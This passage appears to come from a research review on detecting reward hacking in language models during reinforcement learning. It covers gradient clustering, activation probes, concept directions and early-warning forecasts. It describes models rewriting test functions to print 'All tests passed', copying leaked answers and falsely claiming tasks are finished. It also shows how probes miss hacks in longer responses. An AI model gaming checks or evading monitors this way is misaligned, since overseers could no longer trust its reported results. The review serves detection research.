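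Hacks might be more common towards the edge of the cluster, where GPT-5.3 read nothing. The counterfactual test is also sometimes wrong. These effects could explain part of the disagreement, but they would have to be large to explain all of it.

The hacking cluster was much purer, with only 9% to 10% of its responses passing the test at any checkpoint. GRIFT therefore seems better at finding responses that are very likely hacks than at confirming that the rest are honest. A cluster that is 56% honest still provides cleaner training data when only 19% of all responses are honest, as at step 300.

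### Which parts of the method matter

Wang, Pham and colleagues found that GRIFT was faster and more accurate on AR-LSAT with adapters on five layers than with adapters on every layer.

| Training step | Five selected layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
| 15 | 0.815 | 0.760 |
| 20 | 0.779 | 0.690 |
| 25 | 0.771 | 0.720 |

The average gain is nearly 0.07. The experiment does not show that the selection rule found the right layers, because there was no comparison with five layers chosen at random. Using fewer layers might improve detection regardless of which ones are kept.

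Among the methods that worked, the choice of clustering method mattered less. On Big-Math at step 10, agglomerative clustering, which starts with single responses and repeatedly merges the closest groups, scored 0.754, close to the 0.750 for k-means. The same setup scored 0.76 in the comparison with activations. K-means with three clusters scored 0.720. The Gaussian mixture that slightly outscored k-means used two clusters according to the paper's text and four according to its table.

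Three other methods scored exactly 0.5651. Such different algorithms are unlikely to agree to four decimal places unless they produced the same split, which probably put nearly all responses in one group. If so, 0.5651 is close to the score from giving every response in that test set the same label, and k-means beat it by about 0.19. This result would be more favorable to GRIFT than the comparison based on the published counts, in which always answering "honest" scores 0.90 at the same step.

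Response length does not explain the clusters in any simple way. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared the number of characters, words and sentences in hacks and honest responses. On AR-LSAT at step 5, hacks averaged 441 words and honest responses 431. On Big-Math, hacks were slightly longer at step 5 (299 words against 288) and slightly shorter at step 10 (282 against 292). Differences this small and inconsistent would be of little use to a detector. Hacks and honest responses could still differ in wording, but clustering the text embeddings would probably have revealed a strong difference.

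Problem difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. Because of how the counterfactual test works, honest responses come mostly from problems the model can solve, and hacks from problems it cannot. Gradients on hard and easy problems may differ for reasons unrelated to copying. GRIFT could then score well by sorting problems by difficulty, and it would mislabel honest solutions to hard problems. Comparing hacks and honest responses to the same problem would test this, but the paper does not include this comparison.

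### Running time

Wang, Pham and colleagues give running times for AR-LSAT of 2.82 minutes with adapters on five layers, 10.20 minutes with adapters on every layer, and 120 minutes for the full gradient. According to the caption, these are averages per response, but the caption also lists the full setting as taking about 10 minutes, not 120. Elsewhere, they claim a 3.6-fold speedup over using all the model's weights, but that is the ratio of 10.20 to 2.82, so the comparison is with adapters on every layer. Compared with the full gradient, the speedup would be about 43-fold.

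The times are probably not per response. At 2.82 minutes per response, processing one response to each of the 2,297 programming problems would take four and a half days per checkpoint. Computing a gradient requires one forward and one backward pass through the model, which should take seconds at most for a model of this size and a response of a few hundred words. If 2.82 minutes is the time for a whole set, such as the 258 AR-LSAT responses at step 5, each response takes about two thirds of a second. GRIFT would then be fast enough to run at every saved checkpoint, whereas several minutes per response would rule out routine use.

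GRIFT should need less computation than TRACE, which generates many extra answers for each response, but the paper gives no running times for TRACE or the monitor.

### Replications and later work

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of GRIFT. The evidence therefore comes from one paper, which tested it on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with two planted leaks and one set of multiple-choice questions. Detection could be easier in larger models if they represent copying and solving more distinctly, or harder if they mix the two. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because each setting used only one model size.

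Later work has mostly used gradients for other purposes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains two adapters and tries to confine hacking to one of them. The method depends on a separate monitor to flag hacks, and any hack the monitor misses earns a high reward and updates both adapters. In exploratory experiments in toy environments, gradient size did not strongly separate the two adapters, contrary to an earlier report by Shilov and colleagues. This gives some support to GRIFT's choice to discard gradient size, though the setting is quite different.

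*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to steer training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. The method is meant to prevent hacking and does not label responses. *SimHack* (2026) predicts, before reinforcement learning begins, when detectable hacking will appear.

Moya and colleagues come closer to GRIFT's hypothesis. They consider an auditor who can recognise only some kinds of hack, and measure how closely the gradient of those hacks aligns with the gradient of all hacks. When the two align after an adjustment that preserves progress on the reward, acting against the known hacks also works against the unknown ones. GRIFT also relies on different hacks having similar gradients, because it uses a few labelled examples to represent a whole cluster. But Moya and colleagues use the alignment to control training,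 and their experiments do not test whether a single response's gradient is enough to identify that response as a hack.

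## Classifiers trained on activations

A model already computes activations while it writes a response, so a detector that uses them needs little extra computation. The usual method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of labelled responses. Results have varied widely between kinds of hack. The linear classifier in the GRIFT paper had F1 scores of about 0.49 on mathematics problems with disguised hints, while a probe by Wong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.983 on code that overwrites its own tests.

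### Training a linear probe

The simplest probe gives each entry of the activation a weight and adds up the results. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect responses labelled as hacks or honest solutions, and record the activation h_t that one layer produces at each token t.
2. Pool these activations into one vector per response, for example by averaging them.
3. Fit logistic regression to the vectors and labels.
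4. Choose a threshold using labelled responses that played no part in the fitting.

With average pooling over T tokens, the probe's output is

```
h̄ = (1/T) × Σ_t h_t
p = σ(w · h̄ + b),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
```

Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for hacks and close to 0 for honest solutions. Formally, it minimises

```
loss = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]
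```

where y_i is 1 if response i is a hack and 0 otherwise. If h̄ is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is 0.73. To get a false-positive rate of 5% with 200 honest validation responses, a researcher would set the threshold so that 10 of them score above it.

An even simpler way to get w is to subtract the average activation of honest responses from the average activation of hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that such probes easily detect reward hacking by coding agents.

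A linear probe has one weight for every entry of the activation. With more weights than labelled responses, logistic regression can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones, and the probe may be useless on new responses. Such overfitting could explain part of the poor result in the GRIFT paper. The Big-Math sets that Wang, Pham and colleagues describe contain fewer than 400 responses each, while an activation in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 entries per layer.

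### Layers, tokens and pooling

Researchers have used different layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used one layer from the middle of the model. Wong and colleagues tried layers 9, 18, 22, 27 and 35 of 36 and kept the best one for each task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted four classifiers to a coding agent's activations at each of 22 layers, using either the average over tokens or the last token, from either the whole response or only its code. Adding up the scores of all 88 classifiers worked better than the other combinations tested on held-back training data.

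Pooling matters because a hack may take up only a small part of a response. Suppose the 40 tokens that overwrite a test each score +4 on a linear probe, and every ordinary token scores −1. The table shows the effect of surrounding the same hack with more text.

| Pooling rule | 40 hack tokens, 160 others | 40 hack tokens, 360 others |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Average that gives hack tokens 20 times the weight | 3.17 | 2.45 |
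| Highest token score | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With a plain average and a threshold of −0.25, the probe would flag the shorter response and miss the longer one. The highest token score is the same for both, but using it makes false flags more likely on longer honest responses, because each extra token is another chance of a high score by accident.

Kramár and colleagues observed both problems in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that surrounded the request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

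| Pooling rule | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. Probe design also mattered much more than the random starting weights. Dilution should be milder in reward-hacking experiments, where responses are far shorter. Wong and colleagues, for instance, limited code responses to 1,536 tokens.

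The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two. They used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's classification for the remaining 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large.

### An attention-pooled probe

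Wong and colleagues first tried logistic regression on the average activation and on the last token's activation. Both probes were highly sensitive to response length, and the policy easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. The hack would contribute less to the average in a longer response, which would explain why the first probe failed. The last-token probe may have failed because a longer response can end in text that has little to do with the code containing the hack. Scoring every token separately also worked poorly because the scores were hard to combine over long responses.

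They therefore used a probe that learns which tokens deserve the most weight. A small network with 100 hidden units turns each activation h_t into a new vector y_t. Two learned vectors, q and v, then determine the token's weight and score:

```
y_t = MLP(h_t)
α_t = exp(q · y_t) / Σ_s exp(q · y_s)
p   = σ( Σ_t α_t (v · y_t) + b )
```

The weights α_t are positive and add up to 1, so the probe computes a weighted average in which a few tokens can have most of the weight. Each pair of q and v is called a head, and this probe has one.

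Wong and colleagues call their design a MultiMax probe, after Kramár and colleagues. In the original, each head takes the maximum over tokens, but Wong and colleagues describe a maximum over heads, which has no effect when there is only one head. By that description, their probe is an ordinary attention-weighted average.

For training data, they sampled responses from the untrained model and from three training runs that had ended in hacking. The environment's own checks supplied the labels. They fitted the probe to 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest:

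| Environment | Layer | Test responses | AUC | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 22 | 1,577 | 0.983 | 0.918 | 0.921 | about 5.5% |
| Medical chat | 18 | 1,015 | 0.911 | 0.764 | 0.877 | about 17% |
| Biography | 18 | 93 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.765 | about 3% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and the overall accuracy in the paper. Precision and recall are for each probe's best threshold, whereas the training experiments normally used a threshold set for 5% false positives. On medical chat, a stricter threshold would have lowered the recall. Wong and colleagues also chose each layer by its AUC on these same test responses, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. The biography result is the least certain because the figures imply only 34 hacks, of which the probe caught 26.

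### Training on related behaviour

A developer who has not yet found a loophole has no labelled examples of it. Wong and colleagues therefore also trained probes on datasets of related behaviour. They used deception for the coding environment (AUC 0.84), sycophancy for medical chat (0.65) and hallucination for biographies (0.68). These probes scored well below those trained on the actual hacks. Concept directions are another method that needs no examples of hacking.

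The thresholds also transferred poorly. Wong and colleagues set the deception probe's threshold on deception data and then measured its false-positive rate on code:

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate on code | Recall on code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

Raising the intended rate from 5% to 10% quadrupled the number of honest responses the probe flagged. A developer without labelled code responses would have had no warning of this.

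### A detector built on sparse autoencoders

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, first convert activations into a form that may be easier to interpret. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A common version is

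```
z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d z + b_d
```

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to the original activation h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers hope that each entry of z will then correspond to a recognisable concept.

The detector works as follows:

1. Record activations in the model's last four layers as it generates a response.
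2. Convert each activation into 8,000 features with that layer's autoencoder. (An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries.)
3. Standardise the features, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the features vary most.
5. Use logistic regression to give each token a probability of hacking in each layer.
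6. Average these probabilities over tokens, then over layers, and flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

In symbols, with L for the set of layers and T for the set of tokens,

```
p_(t,ℓ) = σ( w_ℓ · PCA_ℓ(Std_ℓ(SAE_ℓ(h_t))) + b_ℓ )
P(hack) = average over ℓ in L of ( average over t in T of p_(t,ℓ) )
```

Standardisation and principal component analysis only shift, scale and combine the features, so steps 3 to 5 amount to one linear probe on the autoencoder's output.

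Wilhelm and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a "control" adapter for each model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and a "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit flawed scoring rules on mostly harmless tasks. They also trained adapters on mixtures of the two. The detector learned only from the control and hack adapters, and GPT-4o judged whether each test answer was a hack. These are the F1 scores for direct answers without a chain of thought:

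| Share of hacking examples in the adapter's training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores are hard to interpret without the share of answers that GPT-4o labelled as hacks. The perfect scores for the control adapters probably mean that neither GPT-4o nor the detector found any hacks. For the hack adapters, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.903, 0.961 and 0.784 if 82%, 92% and 64% of the answers were hacks. Those shares are plausible, so a detector that identifies the adapter but can't tell which of its answers are hacks could produce the scores in the bottom row.

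Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the score over the chain of thought, averaging it over blocks of 64 tokens. In Llama, the score started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the adapter's training data were hacking examples, and was more even with larger shares. Each model's pattern held for reasoning lengths of up to 512 tokens. They conclude that signs of reward hacking often appear early enough to catch before the model finishes its answer.

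### Telling two adapters apart

That conclusion depends on what the classifier learned. The models learned to hack from written examples, not by discovering a loophole through reinforcement learning. (According to an appendix, the fine-tuning used GRPO, but the main text describes training on fixed examples and mentions no reward function.) Wilhelm and colleagues labelled the classifier's training data by adapter, so every token from the hack adapter counted as hacking, even in an honest answer.

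The two adapters differ in much more than hacking, because their training data had different topics, formats and writing styles. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such differences can be visible in activations. It compared fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and the average difference in activations often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For one model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model bring up baking in answers to unrelated prompts. The pattern appeared in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

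A classifier could use a trace like this to recognise the hack adapter on any text. The School of Reward Hacks examples all exploit a scoring rule, so the trace may well be related to hacking. But it would reflect the model's training and could appear in its honest answers too.

The other results fit this explanation. The detector's average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data. The model may have hacked more, but the fine-tuning could also have left a stronger trace, since mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces in the cake-baking model and others like it. Averaging over tokens would also work well if the adapters differ throughout the response. The time courses would then show where in a response the adapters are easiest to tell apart, which may not be where the model hacks.

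The F1 scores for the mixed adapters are better evidence that the method detects hacking, because GPT-4o judged individual answers and the classifier had never seen those adapters. Even so, a model trained on both datasets might answer in the style of School of Reward Hacks whenever a prompt resembles that dataset, and the classifier might be detecting that style instead of hacking. Checking whether it labels the hack adapter's honest answers as honest would test this directly.

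Wong and colleagues labelled each response by what its code did, which mostly avoids this problem. But the untrained model did not hack in the coding environment, so all the hacks in their data came from trained models. Many of the honest responses presumably came from the untrained model, so their probe might have gained some accuracy by detecting other effects of training.

### Labelling responses from one model

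Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking both hacks and honest solutions from the same model. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems. Each attempt allowed up to three rounds of writing and testing code, and in some the model could edit the test file. They used GPT-5.4 to label most attempts based on the final files, the changes to the tests and the results, and used rules to label the rest. A second model agreed with 95.9% of the labels on an earlier set.

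They also compared hacks only with honest attempts at the same problem, computing the AUC for each problem and averaging over the 239 test problems that had both kinds of attempt. This rules out the possibility that the probe simply recognises hard problems, which GRIFT's evaluation does not rule out. None of the test problems appeared in the training data.

With these controls, probes still worked very well. The best detector combined activations with simple features of the final files and reached an average AUC of 0.997. This result depended heavily on labelling failed hacks as hacks in the training data. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained with only successful hacks labelled as hacks had AUCs between 0.133 and 0.650 for attempted hacks, while detectors trained with all attempts labelled as hacks had AUCs between 0.962 and 0.998. An AUC below 0.5 means a detector usually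 scored attempted hacks lower than honest work, presumably because its training data labelled failed hacks as honest.

These hacks were also easy to see. In the problems with editable tests, 98.2% of hacks changed the tests, so comparing the test file before and after would have caught nearly all of them, though it might also have flagged harmless edits. The file features may have helped the combined detector partly because GPT-5.4 had some of the same information when it assigned the labels. The experiment therefore shows that activations can reveal hacking within one model, but it does not show that they reveal hacks the text conceals.

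*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a stricter control to track how a model comes to represent correctness, reward and exploits during training, rather than to classify its responses. It gives every checkpoint the same tasks and solutions and probes how the model assesses them, so a probe cannot score well by recognising whichever exploit the model has just written.

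### Disguised hints and rewritten tests

A linear probe works when hacks shift the activations in roughly the same direction. Rewriting a test almost guarantees such a shift, because the model has to write the name `run_tests` to define a function called that, and the activations at those tokens will reflect it. An attention-pooled probe only has to give those tokens a high weight, although searching the code for the function's name would also find them.

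A response that copies a disguised hint may differ from an honest solution only in where the answer came from. This difference may appear in the activations at only a few tokens, and its direction may vary between problems.

Sometimes the evidence is a mismatch between two parts of the response, which a linear probe cannot detect unless the model has already represented the mismatch. Suppose one entry of the pooled activation is 1 if the written derivation leads to an even number and 0 if it leads to an odd one, and another entry records the same for the final answer. In honest responses, the entries agree, giving (0, 0) or (1, 1). In hacks where they disagree, they are (0, 1) or (1, 0). The linear scores then add up to the same total in both groups:

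```
honest:  b + (w_1 + w_2 + b) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b
hacks:   (w_2 + b) + (w_1 + b) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b
```

No choice of weights can give both hacks higher scores than both honest responses. If a later layer had an entry for "derivation and answer disagree", a linear probe on that layer would separate the hacks from the honest responses. This is one reason the choice of layer can matter more for implicit hacks. A small non-linear network could also compute the mismatch if it received both pieces of information at the same token.

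This probably does not fully explain the linear classifier's low scores on disguised hints, because clustering, which is also a linear rule, did better on the same activations. The counterfactual labels were also noisier than labels obtained by running code. To measure how much the type of hack matters, researchers would need to train the same probe on both types, with the same number of responses and equally reliable labels.

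## Concept directions and early warning

A concept direction can detect hacking without any labelled hacks. To build one, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in one idea, such as taking a shortcut, and use the model's activations on those sentences to find a direction that represents the idea. They can then measure how far a response's activation lies along that direction. Since the direction can be built before training starts, it might reveal a change in the model before hacking becomes common.

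### From sentence pairs to a direction

The usual formula is an average difference:

```
d = (1/N) × Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)
s = h · d
```

Here h_i⁺ is the activation for the sentence in pair i that expresses the concept, h_i⁻ is the activation for its counterpart, and N is the number of pairs. A response with activation h gets the score s. The invented example below uses activations with two entries.

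| Topic of the pair | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Customer survey | (2, 6) | (0, 7) | (2, −1) |
| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The second entry mostly reflects the topic, which both sentences in a pair share, so subtracting removes most of its effect and averaging cancels the rest. A response with activation (2.5, 3) scores 2.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 5, and one with activation (0.5, 3) scores 1.

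Averaging cannot remove other consistent differences between the two sentences. If every shortcut sentence were also informal, d would partly represent informality. The score only ranks responses, so a developer still needs some labelled responses to set a threshold.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* shows how a direction can pick up something unintended. It derives directions from labelled transcripts of a coding agent instead of sentence pairs. One direction comes from comparing passages where the agent hacks with the rest of its reasoning, and the other from comparing passages where it declines to hack with the rest. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.35, although they represent opposite choices. Both kinds of passage come at a decision point, usually just before the agent acts. The paper therefore subtracts one direction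 from the other to remove the part they share.

### Three phases of hacking

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested concept directions in a coding environment much like the one Wong and colleagues used. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could rewrite the test function, `run_tests()`, but weren't prompted to.

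Hacking developed in three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds for both models:

1. Failed hacking (roughly steps 0 to 10). Many responses rewrote the test function from the first step, but with real tests that the model's own code failed.
2. Retreat (steps 10 to 25). The models went back to writing solutions, but solved few of the problems.
3. Successful hacking (from about step 25). The models rewrote the test function again, now with statements that only print a message such as "All tests passed."

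The first phase may not be hacking. In an example from step 5, Phi has to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. Its test expects the answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which is wrong because inserting one letter turns the first into the second. A model trying to guarantee a pass would have no reason to write a test that its code could fail. Phi's behavior looks more like that of a programmer who adds tests and gets one wrong, and training seems to have later turned this habit of adding tests into an exploit.

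Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct responses that could affect each update, and both models started hacking earlier when the cap was lower. The second experiment is better because it makes honest reward scarcer without changing the problems.

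*SimHack* reports a compatible result from 325 training runs on LeetCode. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, possibly because the hard problems, which models rarely solve, were then grouped together later in the run. The three phases are probably not universal, though. The Qwen3-4B model that Wong and colleagues trained did not hack before training, so its runs probably did not begin with a phase of failed hacking.

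### The shortcut direction

Wu and Tang built directions for three concepts: shortcut, deception and evaluation awareness (awareness that something will check the output). For each concept they wrote 80 sentence pairs, none about coding, and used 60 to build the direction and 20 to check it. They took activations at each sentence's last token, from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. Each direction ranked all 20 of its held-out pairs correctly.

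One shortcut pair concerns a metric that counts closed support tickets. The first sentence proposes closing tickets without fixing anything, and the second proposes fixing the underlying problem. The method needs no labelled hacks from the model, but the first sentence does describe a hack in another setting. The researchers had to know what sort of behaviour they were looking for, though not the specific loophole.

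The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate in runs where the models could rewrite the tests, and stayed flat in runs where they could not. The score separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 97.0 on a scale of 100, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 51 to 57.

The other two concepts did worse. The deception score rose only slightly, and the scores of hacks and other responses overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi but hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not as deliberate strategy. The choice of sentences could also explain the difference. Wong and colleagues' deception probe, which used different training data and a more flexible classifier, reached an AUC of 0.84 on a very similar hack.

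Wu and Tang also rebuilt the directions from the same sentences after training. Each new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, whether or not the model had learned to hack. A developer could therefore build a direction once and keep using it, provided that its scores do not affect training, as they did when Wu and Tang later used the shortcut score to change advantages. When Wong and colleagues let a probe influence training, the model's representations drifted even in a run without hacks, and they expect that the probe would then have misclassified later hacks. The 0.99 figure also applies only to how the model represents the sentences, which may differ from how it represents the hacks it writes.

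### An overt hack makes an easy test

Wu and Tang chose this environment partly because rewritten tests are "unambiguously distinguishable" from honest solutions. That also makes the hacks easy to detect. A search for the function's name would find them, as in Wong and colleagues' environment, so an AUC of 97.0 does not show that the activations contain information missing from the text.

The three control directions show that not just any direction would have worked, but none of them is closely related to testing. A direction for "writing tests" or "printing a success message" would be a stricter control. The failed rewrites from the first phase would also be a useful comparison, because they define the function but do not guarantee a pass. If they got low shortcut scores, the shortcut direction must be responding to more than the function's name.

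The token used to compute the score also matters. Wu and Tang write that during training they use the prompt's last token, but they presumably mean the response's last token. The activation at the prompt's last token is the same for every response to that prompt, so it could not separate hacks from solutions. In their examples of successful hacks, the response ends just after the rewritten test function, where the evidence of hacking is strongest. A copied problem ID leaves no such evidence at the end of a response, and the experiments do not test whether the shortcut direction would detect the copying.

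### Signs that come before hacking

An early warning can mean several things. Wilhelm and colleagues looked for signs of hacking before a single response was finished, and GRIFT's earliest tests used checkpoints where hacks already made up at least 18% of responses. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang (June 2026), looks for changes in the model before it hacks often at all. The title abbreviates to PRIME, their name for an ability with three components:

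- judging whether a solution is correct
- predicting whether the verifier will accept it
- reasoning about how to exploit the gap between the two

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competitive programming problems with a verifier that had three loopholes. One of them let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They then measured the three components in three ways. Two language models judged the chain of thought in each rollout. At each checkpoint, the researchers also gave the model a fixed set of problems and solutions, asked it one question per component, and had the judges score its answers from 0 to 5. Finally, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered. (They call the questions "direct probes", but no classifier is involved.)

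The components appeared in the same order on both measures that used the fixed questions. The table gives the training step at which each component passed a threshold.

| Component | From the model's answers | From activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting acceptance | 47 | 43 |
| Reasoning about the gap | 103 | 96 |

Sustained hacking began around step 164, when at least a quarter of the rollouts were hacks at two evaluations in a row.

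The first component's name is misleading because the judges' instructions give a high score to any answer that takes a clear, well-argued position on whether the solution is correct, even if that position is wrong. At step 40, after this component had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged that the output was wrong in 74% of cases. So the early rise shows that the model had begun to take positions on correctness, but those positions became accurate much later.

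Beigi and colleagues combined the answers into one score to forecast hacking. The score was the share of known hacks for which the model's answers got at least 4 on all three components. Sustained hacking began within about 20 steps when the score was near 0.55, within about 40 steps when it was near 0.35, and after more than 60 steps when it was 0.15.

The score also predicted how common hacking would become. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with low scores had a hacking rate of 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had a rate of 37%. Checkpoints with low scores where 15% to 30% of rollouts were already hacks reached a lower rate, 25%.

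These forecasts may partly reflect how long the model had been training. The score and the hacking rate both rise during a run, so among checkpoints that rarely hack, those with higher scores probably come from later in training. Beigi and colleagues control for the current hacking rate but not for the training step. If hacking always began near step 164, the step count alone would give a good forecast. Runs in which hacking begins at very different times would be a better test.

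*SimHack* used such runs and found that the same starting model began to hack at different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts, and that timing varied even between repeated runs. A higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to earlier hacking. SimHack forecasts from behaviour alone. Its simulator learns from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model how hacking spreads, then predicts when half of a larger model's rollouts will be hacks. The median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the larger model. Any warning based on activations should have to beat a forecast like this, although SimHack needs reference runs in which researchers can already recognise the hacks. The PRIME score also depends on known hacks, because its questions are about them.

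A high score does not always mean that hacking is common. An instruction-tuned Llama model reached the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, with a hacking rate of 48%, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 and reached a rate of 65%. In another experiment, Beigi and colleagues switched to the true reward around step 180. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed verifier, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The score seems to measure what the model has learned about exploiting the verifier, which can persist after the hacking stops. However, the model had already practised hacking before the switch, which could by itself explain the quick return.

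### What the activations added

The forecasts above all come from the model's answers, and the results from its activations are more limited. Beigi and colleagues built a direction for each component from the questions that got high and low scores at step 200. On held-out questions, these directions predicted high scores with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Some of this accuracy is to be expected, because the activation at the end of a question helps produce the answer.

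The activations passed their thresholds four to seven steps before the answers did. This lead is small and depends on thresholds for two quantities with different scales. Building the directions also required labels from step 200, so a developer would need directions from an earlier run to get this warning in time.

Activations and questioning both revealed components that the model had not expressed in its chain of thought. About a third of the exploit reasoning revealed by questioning was absent from the chain of thought. Once the concept directions exist, activations are more practical to use because researchers don't have to generate and judge answers at every checkpoint. Researchers can also change the activations to test cause and effect.

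Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested whether activations can warn of an agent's next action. They added exploits, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming a task was finished, to a text-based household game. The agents used adapters trained on ordinary data, hacking examples or a mixture. The adapter trained only on hacking examples had the highest average activation score, but the one trained on an even mixture exploited the game more often, so a high score did not mean an exploit would follow.

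Wilhelm and Kao's activation score still predicted exploits at the next step fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77. They argue that a monitor should also use the model's uncertainty and the situation it is in. Doing so raised the AUC for undesirable actions in general from 0.57 to 0.67. For exploits, adding uncertainty improved the precision-based measure they preferred, but slightly lowered the AUC and the share of exploits caught.

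### Estimating the probability of rare exploits

EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model is to use an exploit while exploits are still too rare to observe. If a model uses an exploit in one of every 20,000 responses, 1,000 samples will probably contain none. Importance sampling samples from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then weights the results to correct for this. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling with gradients to find inputs that lead to rare outputs.

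Suppose a model begins its reasoning with "I could bypass the tests" once in 10,000 responses, and uses an exploit half of the time when it does. The true rate is 0.00005. A second model, which EleutherAI calls the donor, begins this way half of the time. Researchers take 1,000 openings from the donor and let the original model continue each one. About 500 have the suspicious opening, and about 250 of those lead to exploits. Each exploit gets the weight

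```
probability of the opening under the original model / probability under the donor
= 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002
```

The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which is correct.

The method fails when the donor rarely writes the openings that lead to the exploit. Suppose the original model also uses the exploit after an innocent opening, which it writes in 1 of 100 responses and follows with the exploit 1 time in 20. This adds 0.0005 to the true rate. If the donor almost never writes that opening, the samples will not include it, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. The estimate is correct on average only because a very rare sample would get an enormous weight.

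EleutherAI made its donor by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits without any reasoning. When the donor then reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led towards exploits but still looked fairly natural to the original model. EleutherAI compared the estimates with the rates it measured by sampling the original model directly:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured rate | Error |
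|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |

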